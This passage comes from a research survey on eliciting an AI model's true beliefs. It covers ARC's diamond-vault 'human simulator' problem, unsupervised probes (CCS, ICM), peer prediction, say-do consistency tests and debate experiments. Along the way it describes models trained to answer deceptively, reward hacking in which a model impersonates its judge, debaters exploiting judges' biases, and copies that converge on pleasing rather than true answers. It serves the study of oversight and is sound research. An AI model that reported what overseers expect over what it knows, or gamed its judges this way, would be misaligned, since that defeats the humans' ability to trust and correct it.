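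In one method, the part of the system that predicts the rest of the video cannot see the internal state and has to learn about the scene by asking the reporter questions in ordinary language. A human simulator would leave out whatever a person could not infer, which would make the predictions worse, while a direct translator would lose only what human concepts cannot express. The system might still get around this by asking what the input was or by exchanging hidden messages. Limiting the length of answers would make that harder, but would also make the predictions worse if they depended on details that take many words to describe.

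Another proposal has the predictor delegate some of its work to an assistant, an AI that reasons with human concepts. The predictor translates its current state into those concepts, the assistant works out what will follow, and the predictor translates the result back and uses it. If the predictor has already done all the work needed to simulate a person, the assistant cannot save it any effort, so an honest translation seems more useful. In ARC's counterexample, the reporter describes a fictional room with a computer in the corner and says that everything depends on the computer's output. The assistant works out that output, which gives the predictor a calculation it needed even if none of the description is true.

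Usefulness to a person is an even weaker test. The human simulator describes a world that works as people expect and that leads to the predicted video. A person who reasons from that description will predict the video very well, even if the description is inaccurate.

Sam Marks's winning entry would penalise reporters whose answers change abruptly when the world has barely changed. The human simulator's answers do this when the robber's screen goes up between one frame and the next. However, it is hard to define a small change. If the predictor describes the world in sentences, inserting "not" barely changes its internal state but greatly changes the world it describes.

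Other winners proposed training reporters for a series of gradually stronger predictors, keeping each reporter as similar as possible to the one before. Direct translation might be the easiest way to answer for a simple enough predictor, and small updates could then preserve it. This resembles the common hope that a system that is honest early in training will remain so. ARC objected that a predictor might at some point start representing the world in an entirely new way. The existing translation would not work for the new part, and the smallest update might be to add a human simulator for that part alone. The reporter would then be honest about some things and not others, depending on how the predictor represented them.

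### From paper to experiment

Christiano and colleagues also said that, given a powerful AI and little time to prepare, they would train many reporters with different data and different combinations of penalties, and reject any plan that even one reporter associated with tampering. A reporter that fits the training labels but fails elsewhere will probably fail by giving the answer a person would give, so an alarm that no person would have raised deserves attention. This reasoning fails if any reporter has a reason to raise alarms or to disagree for its own sake. Requiring the reporters to agree, as some contest entries did, would be a mistake, because the human simulators could outvote the direct translators.

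They were pessimistic about this approach for large models that learn or plan internally. In 2021, Christiano put the chance that some method works in the worst case at perhaps 50 percent.

Experiments have since tested related ideas. Burns and colleagues found that adding a confidence term to the training objective can help a student to overrule its supervisor, though the supervisor was only a small network. Canavan and colleagues got mixed results in 2026 from a probe trained on easy questions, which makes the choice of training data look less reliable as a remedy. Neither experiment used a two-headed model, penalised a reporter's computing time or asked people to judge hypotheses.

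The method in *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026), which is meant to prepare models for stricter oversight, resembles another idea from the contest. Some entrants suggested training a model on the judgements of increasingly careful evaluators, hoping it would extrapolate to the truth. ARC objected that the model might extrapolate only to a somewhat more careful evaluator, who could still be fooled.

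The penalties are attempts to remove the indifference that Friedl and colleagues' impossibility theorem assumes, so the theorem does not rule them out. Whether a penalty favours the right reporter depends on how the predictor represents the world. Experimenters could measure this for a penalty on computing time by using a network trained to predict the Game of Life, where they know the state of every cell and can make the objects as large as they like.

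## Recovering answers without human labels

Most of the training methods discussed so far depend on human labels, which can only record what people believed. Researchers have therefore tried to recover a model's view without labels, either from its internal computation or from how consistent its answers are with each other. Friedl and colleagues' theorem does not cover methods that read the internal computation. But a model that represents the facts may also represent what people think about them, and a method without labels must distinguish the two.

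### A probe that needs no labels

Each layer of a language model represents its input text as long lists of numbers called activations. A linear probe converts a weighted sum of these numbers into a value between 0 and 1, and developers usually fit the weights to labelled examples. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) introduced contrast-consistent search (CCS), a way to find the weights without labels.

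CCS turns each question into two texts. For "Are cats mammals?", one text ends in "Yes" and the other in "No". The method records the activations for both, then subtracts the average over all the "Yes" texts from the first and the average over all the "No" texts from the second. Without this step, the probe could simply learn which word came last. Let p⁺ and p⁻ be the probe's outputs for the two texts, read as the probabilities that each is true. Training minimises the average over all questions of

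[p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)².

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to one. A probe that always returned 0.5 would achieve that, so the formula includes a second term that is small only when one of the probabilities is close to zero. Outputs of 0.9 and 0.2 give a loss of 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05, while 0.5 and 0.5 give 0.25. The formula does not determine which end of the scale means "true". Burns and colleagues tried both readings and kept the more accurate one, which uses a little information from the labels.

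CCS was right 71.2 percent of the time, averaged over ten datasets and five models. Asking the models directly, with a correction for any bias towards one answer, gave 67.2 percent, and a probe trained on correct labels gave 83.7 percent. Burns and colleagues also began some prompts with wrongly answered questions, to induce the models to keep answering wrongly. This lowered UnifiedQA's accuracy from 80.4 to 70.9 percent, but CCS remained accurate on the same prompts, at 83.8 percent compared with 82.1 percent before. The wrong answers did not mislead most of the other models, so the same test was not possible with those models.

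### Opinions pass the same test

The argument for CCS was that few features other than truth would be consistent in this way, but Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) prove in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that any yes-or-no property of the questions is consistent in the same way. For example, let h be 1 if a certain person would answer yes and 0 otherwise. A probe with p⁺ = h and p⁻ = 1 − h has a loss of zero. The vault's owner accepts "the diamond is safe" exactly when he rejects its negation, so predicting the human answer gives as low a loss as giving the intended answer.

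This theorem does not show that training finds such a probe, or even that a linear probe could express it. Farquhar and colleagues therefore ran experiments, several of which used film reviews that a probe should sort into positive and negative. They first ended each prompt with "Banana" or "Shed", chosen at random. Accuracy on the reviews fell to chance, and many of the CCS probes sorted the prompts perfectly by their last word. They then replaced the random word with a random opinion, such as "Alice thinks it is positive". The probes predicted Alice's opinion well and the review's sentiment badly. However, the prompt described Alice as an expert whose answers everyone copies. With a model trained to follow instructions, the researchers also had to repeat her opinion several times to make the effect as clear.

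In a third experiment, the prompt described Alice's general position in the same words every time but never stated her answer, so the model had to infer what she would say about the topic of each text. On texts about companies, almost half of the CCS probes learned her opinion, although they differed from the others only in their random starting weights. They did fairly well on other topics. This comes close to a human simulator, since the probes found what the model had inferred about a person's view. A perfect probe for Alice's view and a perfect probe for the truth both have zero loss, so a developer could not use the loss to choose between them.

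*Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) describes an attempted fix that extends the step that removes the effect of "Yes" and "No". The method sorts the activations into clusters and subtracts each cluster's average from the activations in it. If the prompts fall into two groups according to Alice's opinion, this should remove the difference between the groups. But the method removes features because they are prominent, regardless of what they represent, so a less prominent human opinion would remain.

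### Models trained to be wrong on cue

Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, created models whose answers differed from their knowledge in a known way. They trained each model to answer correctly when the name "Alice" appeared in the prompt, and to make a particular kind of mistake when the name was "Bob". In the addition task, for example, the model accepts a sum for Bob only if its first digit is one too high, so it labels 25 + 13 = 48 as true for Bob and false for Alice. The researchers trained 96 quirky models, one for each combination of twelve tasks and eight base models.

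The researchers trained probes on the easiest quarter of Alice's questions, using correct labels, and tested them on the hardest quarter of Bob's. This imitates a developer who can check easy answers and wants correct answers to hard questions that the model gets wrong. They scored each probe by the chance that it ranks a random true statement above a random false one. Probes that had learned Bob's answers scored 0.53, and probes that had learned Alice's from her own questions scored 0.87. The best probe, a logistic regression on pairs of "true" and "false" texts, recovered 75 percent of that gap, scoring just under 0.8. When the training questions were not limited to easy ones, it recovered 89 percent.

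CCS recovered 54 percent of the gap when Mallen and colleagues trained it on Alice's easy questions, but only 15 percent when they trained it on all the data, as a developer without trusted examples would have to. The information was present, since a probe trained on correct labels in Bob's own prompts recovered 98 percent, but training with the unsupervised objective did not isolate it once the data also contained Bob's answers.

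Probes worked best in the middle layers. In later layers their results on Bob's questions became less predictable, perhaps because the network was by then preparing its answer. The researchers also tried to detect untrustworthy answers, without correcting them, by measuring how far a question's probe outputs across all layers lay from those for Alice's easy questions. This distance separated Bob's hard questions from Alice's hard ones with a score of 0.95.

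The Bob test rules out the possibility that the probe learned to predict the model's next word, but not that it learned to predict what Alice would say, because Alice is always right. To distinguish a direct translator from a simulator of Alice, the researchers would have to teach the model that she is predictably wrong on hard questions.

### Labels that predict one another

Jiaxin Wen, who led the 2024 study of misled judges, later worked on a method that dispenses with judges. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, have a pretrained model label a whole dataset itself and then train it on those labels. Their algorithm, internal coherence maximisation (ICM), searches for the set of labels D with the highest score

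U(D) = α Σ ln P(yᵢ | xᵢ, all the other labelled examples) − I(D).

P is the probability that the model assigns to label yᵢ for example xᵢ after reading the other examples with their labels. The sum is high if the model can infer each label from the rest, a property called mutual predictability. I(D) counts contradictions, such as two different answers to the same arithmetic problem that are both labeled "true". The number α, usually 50, sets the weight of mutual predictability.

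Four claims illustrate the score: lying is more harmless than honesty, honesty is more harmless than lying, cheating on software tests is more harmless than writing correct code, and writing correct code is more harmless than cheating. Opposite claims must have opposite labels. A model that has learned the concept of harmlessness can infer from "honesty is more harmless" that correct code is more harmless too, so those labels predict each other. Reversing all four labels would satisfy the constraint equally well, but scores lower because the pretrained model assigns it a lower probability.

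Checking every possible set of labels would take far too long. ICM starts with about eight examples that have random labels, then repeats three steps:

- it picks an example and gives it the label the model thinks most probable in view of the others;
- it resolves any contradictions this creates, changing older labels if that gives a higher score;
- it keeps the result if the score rises, and otherwise keeps it with probability exp(Δ/T), where Δ is the (negative) change in the score.

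T starts at 10 and decreases during the search. A change that lowers the score by 5 has a 61 percent chance of being accepted at the first step and about a 1 percent chance after 2,560 steps. This lets the search move away from a poor set of labels early on, while later it mostly accepts improvements.

The table gives the accuracy of Llama 3.1 models after training on different labels, and of CCS probes on three of the four tasks.

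| Task | ICM | Correct labels | Human labels | CCS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is this solution to a maths problem correct? | 77.0% | 78.1% | – | 67.0% |
| Is this answer true? (TruthfulQA, on common misconceptions) | 90.9% | 92.0% | – | 63.0% |
| Which reply is more helpful and harmless? (Alpaca) | 68.0% | – | 65.5% | 53.0% |
| Which of two blog posts did a man write? | 79.7% | 80.5% | – | – |

On the last task, five people who tried it were right only 60 percent of the time. Wen and colleagues also used a version of ICM to label 5,000 pairs of replies, trained a reward model on those labels, and used it to train an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. On average, this assistant did about as well as one trained with a reward model built on Anthropic's human labels. It did better on chat and safety and worse on maths and code. Another Anthropic reward model graded both assistants, so any mistakes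 it made would affect the comparison.

ICM did no better than guessing on a task designed to defeat it, in which the "better" of two poems was always the one that mentioned the sun. It failed because it can find only concepts that are already salient to the model, and a pretrained model's idea of a good poem has nothing to do with the sun. This limit is a good reason to doubt that ICM would work in the vault example.

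Suppose, with invented figures, that the dataset describes a thousand nights and the model is better at telling what the camera shows than whether someone has tampered with it. The model can infer each label with 99 percent probability if the labels describe what the video shows, but with 95 percent probability if they describe whether the diamond is actually there. The sum in the formula is then about −10 for the first set of labels and −51 for the second. Neither set contains contradictions, so ICM prefers the first, which matches the labels that a person watching the video would give.

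The method found the right answers about the blog posts where people mostly failed, but this may not count against the worry, because a model trained on millions of blogs has often seen who wrote them and rarely seen strangers' guesses about it. The facts were probably more salient than people's opinions of them. Opinions are more salient in a test by Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei, who used ICM to label moral judgements in three datasets and found that it outperformed all the pretrained and chatbot baselines. The benchmark answers are themselves human judgements, so a model could get full marks by predicting people perfectly.

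### Easier explanations and harder tests

Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues, in *Eliciting Base Models with Simple Unsupervised Techniques* (2026), asked which parts of ICM made it effective. On the maths and Alpaca tasks, they trained a model on its own first guesses after removing contradictions, and this almost matched training on correct labels. On Alpaca, prompting the model with a single randomly labelled example gave accuracy within a point of prompting it with correctly labelled examples. In a discussion of *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, a commenter who had tried to replicate the method also thought that consistency mattered much more than mutual predictability, the reverse of what Wen and colleagues had concluded.

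The TruthfulQA result may be partly spurious. According to Shrivastava and colleagues, the consistency check for that dataset accepts the labels given to two answers only if they match when the correct labels match and differ when the correct labels differ. The check therefore reveals information about the correct labels. If one answer is obviously false to the model, the model can learn which of the others are false.

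They also had trouble reproducing ICM with the original code and settings. On Alpaca, the accuracy of the labels rose to about 75 percent, then collapsed to 46 percent before the algorithm had labelled 256 examples. A developer without correct labels could not have known when to stop. Other researchers told them of similar problems. The prompts in the original code ended in a stray space, which makes Llama models more likely to output a number next, so the untrained model probably looked weaker than it was. These findings mean that the benchmarks were easy enough for much simpler methods, and that matching the correct labels on them is poor evidence of access to superhuman knowledge. They don't show that coherence is useless.

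Most of the same team then built harder datasets, which Canavan and colleagues used to test CCS, prompting methods and several new probes. They used bootstrapping instead of ICM because it gives similarly accurate labels at a much lower cost. In bootstrapping, a model's own labels serve as examples for its next round of labelling.

Unlike the earlier benchmarks, some of the new datasets were lopsided. A developer who wants to catch malicious commands may have thousands of safe sequences and hardly any malicious ones. When 99 or 100 percent of the training examples were safe, no method trained on them scored above 0.75 at ranking safe sequences above malicious ones. Another test mixed maths solutions with political opinions that have no correct answer. A good method's scores should be more confident for the maths solutions than for the opinions. Several methods ranked the maths solutions well,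 but none produced much more confident scores for them than for the opinions.

Canavan and colleagues tried two remedies. One combined the CCS objective with labels for easy questions, in the hope that the labels would rule out irrelevant features. The other collected many probes and took a weighted vote, in case the truth was among the features they found but wasn't the most prominent one. Neither worked reliably. When the prompt asked whether public statements were correct, only one kind of ensemble followed correctness more closely than political leaning. Probes that follow human opinion could also outvote the others, just as human simulators could outvote direct translators.

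*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) gives a theoretical reason why such methods work, which is also relevant to this weakness. It treats ICM, bootstrapping and debate as ways of increasing the joint probability that a pretrained model assigns to its own behaviour. Choosing the most coherent behaviour then amounts to choosing the one with the shortest description, as measured by the pretrained model. The paper argues that a pretrained model is the best available measure because it comes closest to the distribution that generated the data.

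For a language model, however, that data consists mostly of what people have written. An answer that people widely believe may have a shorter description than one that only the model has worked out. Choosing the shortest description could therefore favour the human simulator, as Christiano feared. How often this happens depends on the topic, since people also write many true things.

### Paying for answers that predict other answers

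Economists have long had to reward honest reports that nobody can check, for example when they ask customers to rate a product. Peer prediction scores each report by how well it helps to predict someone else's. Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, apply it to language models. One model's answer is the source, another's is the target, and a third model, the expert, estimates how probable the target's answer is before and after reading the source's. The source earns

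ln P(target's answer | source's answer) − ln P(target's answer).

The expert earns more for giving accurate probabilities, and every participant takes both of the other roles in turn.

Suppose two participants each form a view on a yes-or-no question. Each view is equally likely to be yes or no, and the two agree 80 percent of the time. The first participant thinks the answer is yes, and the second will report honestly. If the first says yes, its expected reward is

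0.8 ln(0.8/0.5) + 0.2 ln(0.2/0.5) ≈ 0.19.

If the first participant says no, the expert expects the second participant to say no as well and is usually wrong, so the expected reward is −0.64. Lying lowers the expected reward by 0.83 nats, which is the KL divergence between what the expert should believe about the second answer and what the lie makes the expert believe. Peer prediction applies something like the belief-matching rule to the expert, with another participant's answer in place of the state of the world.

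The average reward for honesty, 0.19, is the mutual information between the two answers. It equals the KL divergence between their joint distribution and the one they would have if they were independent. Peer-prediction schemes can use other divergences, as long as garbling an answer never increases the divergence. Participants then cannot gain on average by discarding or scrambling information.

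The guarantee requires all the participants and experts to start with the same beliefs about how everyone's views are related, which economists call a common prior. Honest reporting is then an equilibrium, so each participant does best to be honest if the others are, and no other equilibrium gives anyone a higher average reward. Qiu and colleagues consider this condition unrealistic and prove a weaker result without it. If the participants' and experts' priors all come from one population, honesty is approximately an equilibrium once both groups are large enough. The group sizes their formula gives can be very large. For a yes-or-no question with moderate disagreement (I₀ + L₀ = 2 in their notation), a tolerance of 0.1 nats and 95 percent confidence, it gives about 1,300 participants and as many experts, which is sufficient but may be far more than necessary.

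Qiu and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on 50,000 deceptive answers and then tried to restore its accuracy. Four copies of the model, one of them instructed to deceive, answered questions from 85 subjects, and a 135-million-parameter model served as the only expert. Training on the answers with the highest and lowest scores recovered most of the lost accuracy. It worked better than training on the verdicts of a 7-billion-parameter model that judged the answers directly.

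In separate tests, such judges were worse than random at identifying deceptive models 5 to 20 times their size. Peer prediction still worked when the size gap was more than a hundredfold, and it resisted deception better as the gap grew. This may be because the expert only has to predict another model's answer, which may be easier than determining which model is right.

These results concern a liar among honest models, but every participant may be a human simulator. If the two participants in the earlier example have also seen the camera feed, and both report what a person watching it would conclude, they always agree. Each then earns ln(0.8/0.5) ≈ 0.47 every time, more than twice the reward for honesty. An expert who noticed the habit would become certain of the second answer after reading the first, and the reward would rise to 0.69.

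This does not contradict the theorem, which assumes that each participant has a single private view and chooses only how to report it. Real models can also report the predicted human answer, which all of them can compute. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that their theorems do not cover collusion, but the participants wouldn't have to collude in any ordinary sense. Copies of one model that learned from the same human ratings could separately settle on the predicted human answer, and peer prediction would then reinforce it.

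### Comparing what a model says with what it does

A model's actions may also reveal a belief that it doesn't state in its answers. In *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) give a model a patient's details and ask for the probability that the patient has a certain illness. In a separate conversation, they ask the same model to diagnose the patient as ill or well, or to decline to decide. They then test whether a nearly rational agent that believed the stated probability could have made those choices.

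Such an agent has to meet two conditions. Among patients with the same stated probability, its choices must contain no further information about who is ill. If a model gives a probability of 30 percent for a hundred patients but tends to diagnose the ones who turn out to be ill, it has used information that it did not report. The agent's choices must also shift in a consistent direction as the stated probability rises. The tests require no assumption about how heavily the model weighs a wrong diagnosis. Yamin and colleagues prove that if a model's stated beliefs and choices meet both conditions, no test of this kind could distinguish the model from an agent that sincerely held those beliefs.

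They tested two settings of GPT-5, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Scout on heart disease, diabetes, and fever and crying in small children. All 16 combinations failed the first condition. To measure how badly, they predicted who was ill from the model's stated probability alone, and then from the probability and the model's choice together. Adding the choice reduced the squared error by about 5 percent on average for GPT-5 at its high reasoning setting and for DeepSeek R1, and by 15 percent for Llama. Only one combination clearly violated the second condition, though six others were borderline.

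These cases were deliberately simple, with 200 patients per task, and a model can fail without being deceptive. It may round its numbers, or consider a symptom when choosing a diagnosis but overlook it when estimating probabilities. The stronger models' reports left out fairly little of the information their choices revealed.

The first condition could expose a human simulator if it acts on its own beliefs. Suppose the vault's system reports a 2 percent chance of theft whenever the video looks normal, but on some of those nights it also locks the outer doors. If the thefts happened mainly on the nights it locked the doors, the system had worked out something that it left out of its report. The test compares actions with true outcomes, so the owner could run it only on old cases that someone has since resolved.

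A system that both reported and acted on the predicted human answer would pass. If its training had rewarded it only for a reassuring picture, it might never lock the doors. Yamin and colleagues also say their tests would not rule out deliberate misreporting, because a sufficiently sophisticated agent could choose its actions to match its false reports.

### "Someone said X" and "X is true"

The methods above take a trained model and try to separate its beliefs from everything else it represents. In 2025, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and colleagues proposed a system with that separation built in from the start. Their Scientist AI would have no goals of its own. A world model would propose explanations for the data, each with a probability, and a question-answering machine would use them to estimate the probability that any given statement is true. The world model would treat a sentence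 in the training data as evidence that somebody wrote it. Whether the sentence is true would be a separate, unobserved variable that the world model would have to infer.

In the vault example, the owner says that the diamond is safe after watching a perfectly faked video. He would have said the same if the diamond really were safe, so his remark does not help distinguish a safe diamond from a faked video. In the earlier case with the suspicious feature X, the predictor put the probability of tampering at 98 percent after seeing the video. After the owner speaks, its probability that the diamond is safe stays as low as before, while its probability that he believes the diamond is safe is close to 1. Asking whether the diamond is safe and asking whether the owner believes it is safe therefore have different answers. An ordinary language model learns to continue text, so it can treat a question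 about the diamond as a question about what people usually write next.

The design would therefore separate the model's belief from its prediction of a person's belief, if each variable has the right meaning. This is hard to guarantee, because the problem of the wrong dictionary now arises in the world model instead of the reporter. The variable for "the diamond is safe" could actually mean "a careful observer would say that the diamond is safe".

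The search for explanations gives some protection, because the simplest reason many reports agree is often that they are true. If ten people examine the diamond in different ways and all say it is there, its presence explains their agreement better than ten separate mistakes would. But if all ten watched the same screen, the picture on the screen explains their agreement just as well, and the variable could end up representing the picture. Evidence that does not come from the screen would help distinguish the two, for example if a jeweller later examined the stone and found that it was glass. Developers would need enough such evidence to fix the variable's meaning, and would then have to rely on that meaning staying the same in cases no jeweller examined.

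## Predicting the judge's verdict after hearing the arguments

A human simulator is wrong about the faked camera because it predicts what the owner would say after watching the video. If it predicted what he would say after hearing every relevant argument, including one that exposes the fake, it could be right even though it would still only be predicting a person's answer. The informed verdict is the answer a judge would give after hearing the best arguments. Methods that aim for it let the model predict human judgement but try to make that judgement accurate enough for the prediction to be useful.

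### A market in the judge's final answer

Hubinger (2020), in *AI safety via market making*, proposes training two models together. The market maker predicts the judge's final answer, and the trader writes arguments. For a yes-or-no question, the procedure is as follows:

1. The market maker reads the question and any arguments so far, and gives the probability that the judge will finally answer yes.
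2. The trader writes the argument that it expects to shift this probability furthest, in either direction.
3. They repeat both steps until the probability stops changing.
4. The judge reads all the arguments and gives a final estimate.

Training rewards the market maker for predictions close to the estimate the judge reaches after hearing the arguments, and rewards the trader for arguments that greatly change the market maker's next prediction. The developer then discards the trader and asks the market maker questions. By then, the market maker should anticipate the arguments and immediately give the judge's informed verdict.

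The name comes from an analogy with betting. Suppose a share that pays $1 if some event happens costs 40 cents, and a trader can raise the event's probability to 70 percent. A dollar buys 2.5 shares, worth $1.75 on average. If the trader could instead lower the probability to 10 percent, he would bet against the event at 60 cents a share, and a dollar would return $1.50 on average. He profits by moving the probability away from the price in either direction, so the price is stable only when no available action would do that. In Hubinger's proposal, the event is the judge answering yes, and the actions are arguments.

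Suppose the diamond is gone and the camera feed is fake. The table gives made-up predictions of whether the vault's owner will finally say the diamond is there. It assumes an early stage of training, when the market maker does not yet anticipate the next argument. It compares two owners who differ only in whether they can understand the vault's memory log.

| Latest argument | Owner who understands the log | Owner who does not |
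|---|---|---|
| None | 95% | 95% |
| The weight on the pedestal dropped to nothing at three o'clock | 35% | 35% |
| That sensor has failed twice this month | 80% | 80% |
| The log shows the system rewriting the camera feed just before three | 5% | 78% |
| The best remaining argument | 4% | 79% |

The predictions for the first owner settle near the truth. For the second owner, they settle at almost 80 percent, which is wrong but just as stable. The trader would earn a large reward for getting the second owner to understand the log, but nothing it can write will do that.

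Hubinger requires the trader to be myopic, meaning that it considers only the reward for its next argument. A trader that planned ahead could collect more reward by misleading the judge and then correcting itself. For the first owner, the first three arguments move the prediction by 60, 45 and 75 points, a total of 180, while going straight to the log would have moved it by only 90. Christiano had given up on Katja Grace's older idea of paying a liar whenever his evidence changes your mind because of a related problem, which is that a liar who plans ahead would sell the evidence in tiny pieces. Hubinger expects myopia to be relatively easy to check, because a developer would only need to detect whether the trader plans over several steps, not how far ahead it plans.

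The predictions may never settle. A commenter on the post imagined a judge estimating how many coins in a large collection landed heads. The judge can look at only one coin at a time and counts each unseen coin as half a head, so every coin the trader reveals shifts the estimate by half a head. With 1,000 coins and time to look at ten, the judge's answer will be between 495 and 505, even if 600 landed heads.

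The commenter also pointed out that if the market maker gave the final answer immediately, the trader would earn nothing. The trader could earn more by choosing its arguments at random, so that the market maker could not predict which ones the judge would hear. Hubinger replied that a trader that took account of how its strategy had shaped the market maker would not be myopic in his sense. The commenter doubted that training would produce this kind of myopia, and the two did not resolve the disagreement.

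Gho, Muppavarapu and colleagues (2025), in *From Competition to Coordination*, tried the procedure with existing language models. The same model played both parts, giving up to ten predictions and stopping when the last three were within 0.2 of each other. For the Qwen models, the last prediction was more accurate than the first by an average of 6 to 10 points on each of five datasets. For the GPT models, the average change ranged from a loss of 1 point to a gain of 2.7.

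This is only a partial test of Hubinger's proposal. Nobody trained the models, and the market maker revised its own opinion instead of predicting a separate judge's. The stopping rule is also loose. Predictions of 0.45, 0.55 and 0.64 would count as settled, although they have crossed from "no" to "yes" and are still rising.

### Debate as a way to check long arguments

Market making grew out of debate, which researchers have tested much more. In *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018), two AI systems each answer a question and then take turns making short statements, and a judge picks the winner. The paper's central claim is that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If so, a system that expects a capable opponent does best by being honest, and developers can train systems to debate well by having them play against themselves.

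The judge does not need to hear every argument. Suppose the question is the sum of 1,024 numbers, and the judge can only add two numbers at a time. Alice states the total and the sums of the two halves. If the total is wrong but the halves add up to it, at least one half is wrong, and Bob identifies a wrong one. Alice then splits that half the same way, and after ten splits in all they reach a single number that the judge can check.

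Irving and colleagues prove more generally that if both systems play perfectly, debate lets a judge who can do only quick calculations settle any question in PSPACE. This is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes. A judge who hears only one system can settle questions in NP, which have short proofs that the judge can check. Irving and colleagues call this an analogy, because real judges make mistakes and training may not produce perfect play.

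The commenter who raised the coin example thought market making would need about as many arguments as there are numbers to add, because the judge has no reason to trust a claimed sum for half the list. Hubinger replied that the trader could support such a claim by citing the market maker's prediction for the smaller sum. This works if every claim depends on simpler ones that the judge can eventually check. But the trader might justify "8 − 5 = 2" by citing a prediction that 2 + 5 = 8, and justify that prediction by citing the first claim. In a debate, an opponent could point out this circular reasoning if the circle was short enough.

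### Experiments with judges who lack information

In the first experiment, the judge was an image classifier that saw only six pixels of a handwritten digit. It was right 59.4 percent of the time without debate, and 88.9 percent when two systems that could see the digit chose pixels to support rival answers. The systems could give the classifier information it lacked, and they could not lie about a pixel. Irving and colleagues note that this condition is essential, since debating how a coin landed is useless if nobody can reveal the coin.

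Many of the early experiments with text also hid information from the judge. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) summarises this work. In 2022, Parrish and colleagues found that short debates about long passages did not make judges more accurate. Michael and colleagues in 2023 and Khan and colleagues in 2024 had more success when the debaters could read a passage that the judge could not see. They compared debate with consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for an assigned answer that is right half the time. Recchia and colleagues report that stronger advisers made judges less accurate in Khan and colleagues' study because judges agreed with them more often. Later in 2024, a Google DeepMind team tested weak language models as judges and found that, when nothing was hidden from the judges, debate did not consistently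 beat asking them directly.

Recent experiments use human judges who know little about the subject or have mistaken beliefs about it. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman and colleagues (2025) asked people to assess factual claims about COVID-19. Their accuracy rose by 6.9 percent after a debate and fell by 1.3 percent after consultancy.

Carro and colleagues tested 507 people on little-known developments such as mirror life, hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules. About half the participants started with a false general belief about the topic. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated, each making three statements of up to 100 words. They had no hidden text to quote, so their advantage was what the model already knew. Language models also judged the debates.

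| Judge | What the judge read | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | A single adviser | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| People | A debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Groups of people, votes weighted by confidence | A debate | 45.8% | 65.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | A debate | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | A debate | 85.3% | 79.0% |
| Gemma-3-4B | A debate | 72.3% | 47.5% |

The changes for people and groups who read debates were statistically significant, but the comparison with consultancy is less favourable to debate than it looks. The people who read debates started below chance. If the debates had only confused them into answering at random, their accuracy would still have risen to 50 percent, and that rise would account for more than half of their gain. Answering at random would not have raised the accuracy of the people who heard a single adviser.

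Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, tested whether a debater's style could outweigh the evidence. Their 369 judges had to identify the culprit in a detective story they had not read, so they depended on the debaters for the facts. The researchers rewrote one side's speeches to exploit common biases. On average, this moved verdicts 8.6 points (95 percent interval 2.9 to 14.2) towards that side, whether it was accusing the culprit or an innocent suspect.

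The study included only rewritten debates that had changed the verdict of at least one of six language models, so ordinary debates may show a smaller effect. Judges were right 63 percent of the time when the side accusing the culprit spoke first and 41 percent when it spoke second. However, there were only four stories, each with a fixed speaking order, so the two in which that side spoke first may have been easier.

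### Experiments with judges who lack skill

A judge may have all the evidence and still be unable to evaluate it. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) gave weaker language models a programming problem or visual puzzle and had them judge a stronger model's answer. In consultancy, the stronger model defended its own answer. In debate, a critic also said whether it agreed, and why. Adding the critic improved the judge's verdicts in three of five pairings of models, mainly because the judge accepted fewer wrong answers, and made no difference in the other two.

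Debate helped in the three pairings where the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of just summarising them. Neither condition held in the other two pairings, where debate did not help. Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, but the second condition is a problem for the vault, because an owner who cannot read the memory log cannot check what a critic says about it. Removing the rebuttals made no measurable difference, so the benefit came from a single independent criticism rather than a long exchange.

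*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer et al., 2026) tested what happens when a developer trains a model on a judge's verdicts. A model similar to Gemini 2.5 Flash solved difficult mathematics problems, and the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite judged the solutions. In the debate version, the same model also learned to act as a critic, receiving a higher reward when the judge rejected the solution. The judge never saw the correct answers, which the researchers used only to measure accuracy.

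Without a critic, the model's reward kept rising after its accuracy began to fall. By 60 percent of the way through training, almost all of its solutions contained remarks in which it impersonated the judge or a critic. With a critic, accuracy peaked at 74.7 percent instead of 72.6 and then stayed near that level. Training on the correct answers reached 77.3 percent, so debate closed about 45 percent of the gap between that result and training without a critic. Kenton and colleagues consider the stability more important than the higher peak, because a developer without correct answers would not know when to stop training.

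The critic had to keep its criticism to 50 to 150 words. In early trials without a limit, it wrote at great length and won almost every time. Kenton and colleagues think that debate training will exploit the judge by default unless something restricts the players. They also rewarded a critic directly for persuading the judge of the correct verdict, but it learned only slowly. A separate test showed that the model could learn to tell right solutions from wrong ones, so persuading this judge of the truth was hard even when the critic could recognise it.

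### Why an extra debater could turn truth into lies

*Rational Alignments of Superintelligences via Debates* (Sornwanee, 2026) analyses a debate in which all the AI systems know the right answer and the judge does not. The judge keeps a score s for each possible answer and gives that answer a probability proportional to eˢ. Each piece of evidence for a false answer adds 1 to its score, and each piece for the true answer adds 1 + λ, so λ measures how much easier the truth is to support. The judge updates like a Bayesian who ignores that someone chose the evidence to persuade, which Sornwanee calls selection neglect.

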